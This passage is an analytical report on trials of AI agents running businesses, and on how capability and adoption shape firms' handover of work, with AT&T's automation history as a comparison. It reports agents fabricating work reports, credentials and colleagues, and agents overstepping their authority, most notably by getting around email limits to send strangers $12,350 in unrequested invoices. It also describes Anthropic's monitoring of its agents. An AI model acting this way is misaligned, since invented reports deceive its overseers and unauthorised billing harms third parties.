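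The head of technology once gave Ratliff a detailed report that mobile performance was up 40%, although nobody had done any development. Kyle invented a Stanford degree and a seven-figure investment in the company. The agents stored such inventions in memory and later recalled them as facts. This is a longer-lasting form of the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured, in which errors already in the transcript lead to more. Deleting old turns from the transcript helped the models they tested, but a firm can't safely delete its agents' records unless it knows which ones are false.

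Ratliff estimated that 10% of what the agents told him was made up. Because he couldn't tell which 10%, he had to check all of it, and being the only human executive gave him more work. The agents rarely kept a project going unless he prompted them. But when he joked about a company offsite, they exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours about venues and dates, and used $30 of computing before he shut them down.

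Even so, the agents produced a working prototype within three months when their work was tightly structured. The app, Sloth Surf, browses the web for people who want to procrastinate and emails them a summary. It has some users but had earned nothing by May 2026.

### Seven models and $300 each

Bottleneck Labs gave its agents much more freedom. Each had an unlocked computer, a checking account, an email address and a Stripe payment account, and was told to make as much money as it could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the seven agents together sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing except $5 that one agent paid itself. They spent about $360 of their combined $2,100. Computing cost about $2,800 more, or $400 per agent, which was more than any of them had to invest.

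They also billed strangers for $12,431, nearly all of it through one agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. This agent offered to audit software code, and emailed free reports to the owners of public projects, hoping to sell them a fuller version. When its email service limited its messages, it subscribed to a second service, which temporarily blocked it too. It then worked out that Stripe emails anyone who receives an invoice, and issued 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for audits that nobody had ordered. Grok 4.5 sent job seekers unwanted offers to rewrite their CVs, hit its own email limit, and then also sent invoices, totaling $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and voided the bills.

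Most of the other agents did too little. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and one slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

The lack of revenue proves little, because a person with $300, three days and no reputation might not sell anything either. The invoices are more informative because they show what an agent may do when its first plan fails and nobody has to approve the next one. The fault also differs from the one in Anthropic's shop, where the agent gave customers too much. Petersson told Inc. magazine that developers increasingly train models to be "more ruthless" in pursuing goals, so a firm that replaces an overgenerous agent with a newer one might find the new one too ruthless.

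### Which failures a longer time horizon would cure

The failures in these trials fall into four groups: lost memory, invented facts, weak commercial judgment and acts outside the agent's authority. If agents' time horizons keep growing, some of these failures should become rarer, but others may not.

Agents in several trials lost track of information they needed. Luna lost its attendance policy, the Fortune agent lost orders, and HurumoAI's agents gave the intern tasks and forgot them. One of them dismissed her by voicemail and later messaged her as if she still worked there. A longer task horizon should help, because an agent can't finish a long task if it forgets the start. But METR's tests are reliable only up to sixteen hours of work, and Luna had to remember a rule for four months. The Fortune agent's trouble came from the number of requests, and METR doesn't count many short tasks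 as one long one. Ordinary software may be a quicker fix. Anthropic gave its shop agent a customer database and reminders, and a monthly calendar entry could have prompted Luna to review attendance.

Some agents invented facts. At one of Andon Labs' machines, an agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts. When a founder questioned this, the agent gave the tool's name and listed its inputs. Another agent invented a pricing team and, when a founder asked who was on it, made up four names. Longer task horizons would fix part of this problem. A program that relies on a nonexistent function will usually fail its test, so an agent that often writes such programs can't reach a long horizon. But an agent loses no marks on a coding test for inventing a colleague to reassure a customer.

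**Weak commercial judgment** probably cost the businesses the most. It caused the steepest fall in the value of Anthropic's first shop, and it would have bankrupted the machine with the happy hour if Andon Labs had filled the orders. Yet most of these mistakes were on short tasks. A shopkeeper needs only a minute to see that $100 is a good price for $15 of soft drinks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a 50% time horizon of about an hour on software tasks. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays Andon Labs' account of the café's agent ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Anthropic suspects that many of its agents' bad deals came from training models to be helpful. If so, developers could fix the problem by changing the training, and when they fixed it would depend little on the trend in time horizons.

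Some agents acted outside their authority. Anthropic's shop agent tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no power to employ anyone. Another of Andon Labs' agents created its own board of directors and made a customer the chairman. The problem could get worse as agents take on longer tasks. Qwen's agent got around its email limits with a multi-step plan, and a more capable agent would find more such plans. A firm can limit the damage by withholding payment powers or requiring approval, but each approval keeps a person involved in running the business.

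### What people still did, and why

| Work that people did | Trials | What required it |
|---|---|---|
| Restocking shelves, opening the shop, watching for theft | Project Vend, Andon Market | Capability: the agents had no robots |
| Signing the lease, obtaining permits | Andon Market | Outside institutions |
| Employing the clerks and guaranteeing their pay | Andon Market | Outside institutions, and the organisers' wish to protect staff |
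| Supplying bank, payment and email accounts | Bottleneck Labs | Probably outside institutions, since providers want an identifiable owner |
| Approving purchases | Project Vend, Andon Market | Capability: the organisers didn't trust the agents' spending |
| Prompting, reviewing and carrying out a dismissal | Andon Market | Capability for the prompt; the organisers' caution for the rest |
| Checking whether reported work existed | HurumoAI | Capability |
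| Stopping bad deals and voiding invoices | Project Vend, Bottleneck Labs | Capability |

Petersson told USA Today that Luna had "full autonomy" apart from the lease, but Moneywise, which quotes him, reports that Andon Labs approves significant purchases. According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults "the Board" when a tool breaks or a strategic question comes up. Neither account gives the share of decisions that people changed, which a firm would most want to know.

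In these trials, the agents' limited capability seems to have been more of a constraint than the demands of outside institutions. Institutions mostly required a person only once, but the agents were unreliable enough to need checking every day. Andon Labs had to sign only one three-year lease, while Ratliff had to check his agents' claims for as long as he used them. The main exception is LinkedIn, which banned all of HurumoAI's agents under its rules against bots, including one that had more than 300 connections. The evidence on institutions is limited, however, because the organisers lent the agents their own legal identity. None of the trials tested whether a landlord or a bank would deal with a firm that had no people behind it.

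Petersson estimates that agents could replace people in a vending business now, in a company like Walmart in perhaps two years, and in health care in five. Lichtenberg attributes the differences to regulation and the unpredictability of physical work, not to intelligence. Andon Market doesn't fit that explanation well. The shop had permits and clerks, and the café in Stockholm passed a labour inspection, but Luna still struggled with the manager's work of handling rotas, stock and staff.

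### The missing comparison

None of the organisers ran a similar business under a human manager for comparison. A new boutique can easily lose money in its first four months, so nobody can tell how much of the $62,000 loss Luna caused. The founders didn't expect the shop to be lucrative and wanted mainly to learn where agents fail. Anthropic's trial also had unusual customers, many of whom were trying to trick the agent. An ordinary shop would have fewer such customers, but they would be trying to get something more valuable than a cheap tungsten cube.

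The organisers also have a stake in the results. Anthropic sells the models. Andon Labs's profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator, describes the startup's business as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent meant to run any company. Comical failures also bring publicity, and Barmann calls the shop a marketing tool with no other clear purpose. The organisers' admissions that the agents lost money and needed rescuing are still more believable than Petersson's claim that people could hardly do better, because the admissions count against their products.

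Four trials are too few to separate the effect of the model from the effects of the business, the tools and the customers. Anthropic has also replaced every model that ran its shop in 2025, so a current agent may make fewer errors than those models did. This caveat applies less to the Bottleneck Labs trial, which used models from the summer of 2026.

Petersson suggests a cheap way to get the missing comparison. A company could have an AI run a "shadow copy" of its business alongside the real one and note where the AI fails. For example, an insurer could give agents the same claims as its forty staff, pay out only on the staff's decisions, and count how often the agents' decisions would have cost it money. This would measure the agents' judgment at little risk, but not how claimants would react to them.

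The startup Skyfall AI plans a test closer to a real handover. In July 2026 it was looking for a small software or online retail business to buy for up to $1 million, according to *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026). Its AI would take over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations as people gradually withdrew. The founders first tried the AI on a theme-park video game. Because the business would already have customers and accounts, its results from the year before the purchase would provide a rough baseline for judging the AI's performance.

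Skyfall aims to double the company's revenue in six months. Revenue is a poor test, because an agent can raise it by selling below cost, as Claudius did with tungsten. Better evidence would be an audited profit, after the cost of computing and the staff who supervise the AI, together with a count of how often those staff had to step in.

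## What working firms show about capability and adoption

The organisers of those trials built each business around an agent. An established firm already has staff, customers and old software, so its use of agents depends on adoption as well as capability. Adoption here means finding uses for agents, connecting them to the firm's systems and reorganising work around them.

The two explanations for slow handovers make different predictions. Suppose two insurers receive similar claims and can buy the same agent. If capability is the limit, both should hand over about the same share of claims, and that share should jump soon after a better agent goes on sale. If adoption is the limit, one might hand over half its claims and the other none, and a better agent would change little at either.

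The test has weaknesses. Developers release models so often that almost any increase in use follows a release. Two similar insurers may also have different thresholds, perhaps because mistakes cost one of them more, and their use of AI would then differ even if capability were the constraint. The most useful evidence comes from the rare cases in which either capability or adoption changed while the other stayed fixed.

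### Where adoption is easiest

AI developers should find agents easier to adopt than other firms do, because their staff understand the technology, get new models first and work mostly with code and text. If agents still can't work alone at these firms, limited capability is more likely to be the reason than it would be at an insurer.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale, devised by Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3,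 and none had reached AL5.

This looks like the jump that the capability explanation predicts, and it came soon after a large gain in METR's 80% time horizon. But Anthropic's staff may have become better at delegating over the same months, so the timing fits both explanations.

The scale may also make the change look more sudden than it was. A task counts as AI-led once it moves from AL3 to AL4, so small improvements in many tasks can raise the index a lot. About two-thirds of the work was still at AL3 in August, so another modest improvement could produce another large rise.

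Anthropic produced the ratings itself. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. If Claude overestimates its own contribution, the index could therefore be too high. Anthropic's staff surveys also had problems, and METR's (2026) review of the company's February risk report recommended larger samples, different framing and more finely graded answers.

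Work at AL4 belongs to stage two of a handover, because people still check it. Anthropic has gone further in monitoring its agents for dangerous behaviour. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August, and that an automatic monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of their decisions. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. This is management by exception, though the monitors check for dangerous behaviour, not bad research.

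Reviewing agents' work still takes a lot of human time. Anthropic published a study of its own workforce in October 2026. BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August the agents employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. Yet these agents spent around 80% of each session waiting for a person's instructions, decisions or approval. A Russian account, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), adds that reading all the output of these sessions could take some teams more than half the working week. It also notes that the agents' hours measure computing and tool use, not useful work.

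If people answered at once, a session that is 80% waiting would finish five times as fast with the same model. The delay is consistent with either human attention or agent reliability being the main constraint. Agents wait partly because people don't trust them to carry on alone, and a more reliable agent would need fewer answers and less review. Anthropic could therefore reduce the delay by hiring reviewers or by building a better agent.

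OpenAI's results point more clearly to reliability. In September 2026 the company said it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. If, hypothetically, 70% of such tasks succeeded, agents would have completed fewer than 35% by themselves, so a firm that took 70% as the success rate of unsupervised agents would overestimate it by more than a factor of two.

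Later that month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A developer can therefore hold back a more capable model because it is not dependable enough to be given its tasks.

METR's outside study of Anthropic, which ran from August to October 2026, gives a better idea of the overall effect. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, drawing on the Associated Press, reports that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. It also found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements. Anthropic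 removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the public version, so readers have to take more on trust than usual.

In informal polls, some Anthropic employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Even if they were right, the company as a whole could still be moving only twice as fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

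1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

times as fast. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the total speed-up is only 1.8. Anthropic has cited the same law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the company's constraint as Claude wrote more of the code.

AI has changed whom Anthropic hires more than whether it hires. Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of its new technical hires, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. In an April survey, around a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI. But the company nearly tripled in size in a year, so it employs more juniors than before, even though their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%.

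### Surveys and payment records

Ordinary firms have changed much more slowly. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, an August 2026 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Time horizons that double every four months would have quadrupled in that time. The survey is a crude test of the threshold claim, however, because it counts a firm as a user whether it drafts emails with a chatbot or lets agents settle all its pet insurance claims. A firm that moved from one to the other would not change the total.

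McKinsey asked firms about a step closer to a handover, scaling up agents. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were doing this, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Deep use is also uncommon in other surveys. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* cites a 2026 working paper in which eight in ten senior executives said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their organisation. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI use, summarises a study of the large American companies in the S&P 500, covering 2016 to 2025. The study found that 11% had integrated AI deeply into their business processes and 10% used it to produce goods or deliver services.

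Low use alone fits either explanation, but differences between firms are more informative. Another study in the same review, covering Europe and the United States from 2019 to 2024, found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4%, with the gains concentrated in large firms. Small firms can usually buy the same software, so the large ones must have had some other advantage, such as more data, specialist staff, or enough work to justify the cost of setting it up.

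Willison (2026) cites July 2026 figures from Ramp, which provides payment cards to 70,000 businesses. Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July but accounted for 3.5% of these customers' spending on Anthropic's models that month. If spending was even across the month, that is about 14% of spending in the eight days the model was available. Some customers that were already set up to use AI models evidently switched within days, as the capability explanation predicts.

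However, they were mostly replacing one model with another in an existing set-up, which needs little reorganisation. The records don't show whether they also gave the new model work that people had been doing. Many customers didn't switch. The older Opus 4.8 had the largest share, at 28%, and two models from the still older 4.6 generation together had 15%.

Firms that connect a model to their own software seem ready to delegate to it. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 Economic Index that 77% of business use through such connections followed automation patterns, in which the user hands over a task instead of working through it with the model. In the company's chat application, the figure was about 50%. A firm would build a connection mainly for the tasks it expected to delegate, so the 77% doesn't measure how much of those firms' work was ready for AI.

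### More code, but not much more software

Programming is a better test than most work because developers have adopted AI quickly and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise to match (*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, MIT Sloan, September 2026).

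These numbers would fit Amdahl's law if coding had originally taken about 36% of the time needed for a release. Making that part 2.8 times as fast would make the whole process 1.3 times as fast. In that case, even an agent that wrote code instantly would raise releases by no more than 56%. The calculation is rough because 180% is the top of the range and some of the extra code may have had little value.

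Poor code may explain some of the shortfall, but probably not all of it. The review of AI use also summarises a 2026 study by Chen and Stratton, who had records of 200 million work events and knew when each firm adopted the coding tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor. They found moderate gains in coding and in completed tasks, with no loss of quality.

So a better coding agent would do little for a software company whose releases are held up by design decisions, testing or approval. An agent that could also handle that work might help a great deal. The results weaken the case for using a coding milestone as a trigger, but they leave open whether a broader gain in capability would work as a trigger.

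### The same tools in different hands

The cleanest evidence on adoption comes from *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), an experiment with 515 high-growth startups. The researchers told some of the startups how other firms had reorganised their production around AI. According to the chaining paper by Demirer and colleagues, tools and training were the same for all the startups, and only what the founders learned about reorganisation differed.

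The informed startups found 44% more uses for AI than the others, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue. Both groups had equally capable AI available, so the informed startups had previously been leaving a lot of it unused. Kim, Kim and Koning call the difficulty of discovering where AI creates value in a firm's production the "mapping problem".

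The rise in average revenue can mislead, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. Suppose nine startups in ten earn $100,000 with or without the information, while the other one earns $1 million without it and $2.7 million with it. Average revenue is then 1.9 times as high with the information, although most startups earn no more than before. The increase in uses is better evidence than the near-doubling of revenue that limited adoption was holding firms back.

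The experiment also didn't produce anything like full AI operation. The informed startups wanted 39.5% less outside capital, but their demand for labour didn't change, and they grew without hiring more people or replacing the people they had. The researchers didn't give some startups a better model while holding knowledge fixed, so the experiment can't rule out that a more capable agent would also have increased use.

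*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) studies startups, which had no old organisation to rebuild. It compares those built around AI with others of the same age in the same industry. The AI-native firms had 25% fewer people. Their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower, and their hierarchies were half a level of seniority flatter.

These firms still employed about three people for every four at a comparable startup. If old habits and structures were the only obstacle to running without staff, they should have employed far fewer. This is some evidence that capability limits a handover even where reorganising is easy. It is not decisive, because the firms date from 2020 to 2024, when agents were much weaker, and founders who build around AI may differ from other founders in ways that affect how many people they hire.

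### A sudden cut at Block and a partial return at Klarna

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, looks most like a firm crossing a threshold. In February 2026 it announced it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI tools had changed how a company could work and pointed to a recent jump in the tools' capabilities.

Block's history suggests that it might have cut many of these jobs without any advance in AI. It had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and nearly 13,000 four years later. Dorsey had already set a limit of 12,000 in 2023, when agents could do very little. Even after the cut, Block would have about 50% more employees than before the pandemic.

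An announcement of job cuts also shows when a firm dismissed people, not when agents took over their work. If more capable models made 4,000 jobs unnecessary at Block, they should have made a similar share unnecessary at other payments companies, and cuts should have followed there within months. If only a few chief executives made such cuts, how they ran their companies would explain the cuts better than capability would. Block's later record on outages, product releases and rehiring would be better evidence than its stated reason for the cuts.

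Klarna, a Swedish payments company, adopted AI for customer service early and then partly reversed course. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the first month, doing work equivalent to that of 700 full-time human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

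Klarna kept the assistant, so this is better described as a correction to how the company had counted costs than as a return to the old way of working. The assistant's lower price didn't amount to cost parity if poor answers lost Klarna future business. A firm can discover such losses only after customers have had time to leave, so it may hand over work before agents are ready and find out a year later.

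Klarna's 2024 assistant was far weaker than current agents, so the company's experience is limited evidence about them. It still casts doubt on the idea that firms guided by their costs will switch to AI at the right moment.

### AT&T's telephone operators

We have to look to an older technology to see a handover from beginning to end. Telephone operators once connected every call by plugging wires into a switchboard, and in the 1920s they made up more than half the workforce of AT&T, then the largest employer in the United States. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919 or convert its last manual exchange until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) studied why the company took so long to replace its operators in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*.

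Early mechanical telephone switches weren't good enough to replace operators. In AT&T's trials in the early 1900s, they produced no worthwhile savings and no better service than operators. They matched operators for speed and accuracy only in the following decade, and in 1917 AT&T began advising its local companies to install them in large cities.

By then AT&T had built its whole business around operators, who recorded the length of calls for billing, helped callers who didn't know a number, and handled emergencies. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, which nobody could do on a dial with only digits, so AT&T added letters. It also had to issue new handsets and directories, rewire exchanges, teach customers to dial, and get regulators to approve new prices.

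Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why automating one task can be worse than automating none. Suppose a unit of service costs $1 before any savings. Automating call switching saves 20 cents, automating the work that depends on it saves another 20, and doing both the same way, whether by hand or by machine, saves 30. If people do everything, the unit costs 70 cents. If AT&T automates only the switching, it gains 20 cents but loses the 30, and the cost rises to 80. If it automates both, the cost falls to 30 cents. A manager who tested the new switch without changing anything else would conclude that it didn't pay.

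Feigenbaum and Gross searched newspapers and company records and identified 688 cities that had begun switching to dial telephones by April 1940. Most were small enough for everyone to switch at once. They used census data to compare telephone workforces before and after the switch with those in cities that had not yet switched, focusing on cities of up to 100,000 people.

The switch cut the number of operators by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30%, while the numbers of clerks, mechanics and managers grew. AT&T's engineers had expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators. Many operators kept their jobs even though the technology changed overnight, because machines took over only the routine calls. Those who stayed handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. They were older on average, which suggests that the remaining work needed more experience.

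Dial service spread slowly across the country. It reached 32% of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the rest took almost four more decades. The Depression and the Second World War caused delays, but Feigenbaum and Gross find those delays too short to explain why the last part took so long. They attribute it to the size of each local market.

A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1) ÷ 2 possible connections, which is more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. Operators in a large city therefore had a far more complicated job than those in a small town. If a mechanical system costs F to install and saves s for each possible connection, it pays once the number of subscribers exceeds roughly

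√(2F ÷ s)

A town with a tenth as many subscribers as a city saves only about a hundredth as much, but equipping its exchange would probably cost more than a hundredth as much. As machines improved and towns grew, smaller and smaller places passed the threshold.

The order in which cities switched fits this account. By 1940 AT&T had at least partly mechanised 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample, 79% of those ranked 51 to 100, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Cities where more young women already had jobs were no more likely to switch, so a general shortage of potential operators doesn't seem to have determined the order.

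Sudden local changes added up to a gradual national one, as we should expect if thresholds differed from place to place. The constraint also changed over time. A better switch would have helped most in 1900, but by 1920 AT&T also needed a new numbering system and customers who knew how to dial. In a small town in 1950, the switch worked and people knew how to dial, but there were too few calls to cover its cost.

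AT&T had little competition for most of this period, and rivals might have forced it to move sooner. The same change took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia, but state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither case shows the effect of competition. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that competition might even have slowed automation, because splitting customers among several companies would have left each with less to gain from an expensive machine.

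AI agents should spread faster than telephone switches did, since a developer can copy software without building anything in each town. An insurer's savings also grow in proportion to its claims rather than with their square, so small insurers are still at a disadvantage, but less of one than small towns were. Suppose connecting an agent to old record systems costs $2 million and the agent saves $9 on each pet claim, as in the earlier example where it cost $11 instead of a handler's $20. An insurer with a million claims a year recovers the money in less than three months, while one with 50,000 needs almost four and a half years. If a software company sold a ready-made connection for $200,000, the smaller insurer would need only about five months, even if the agent itself did not improve.
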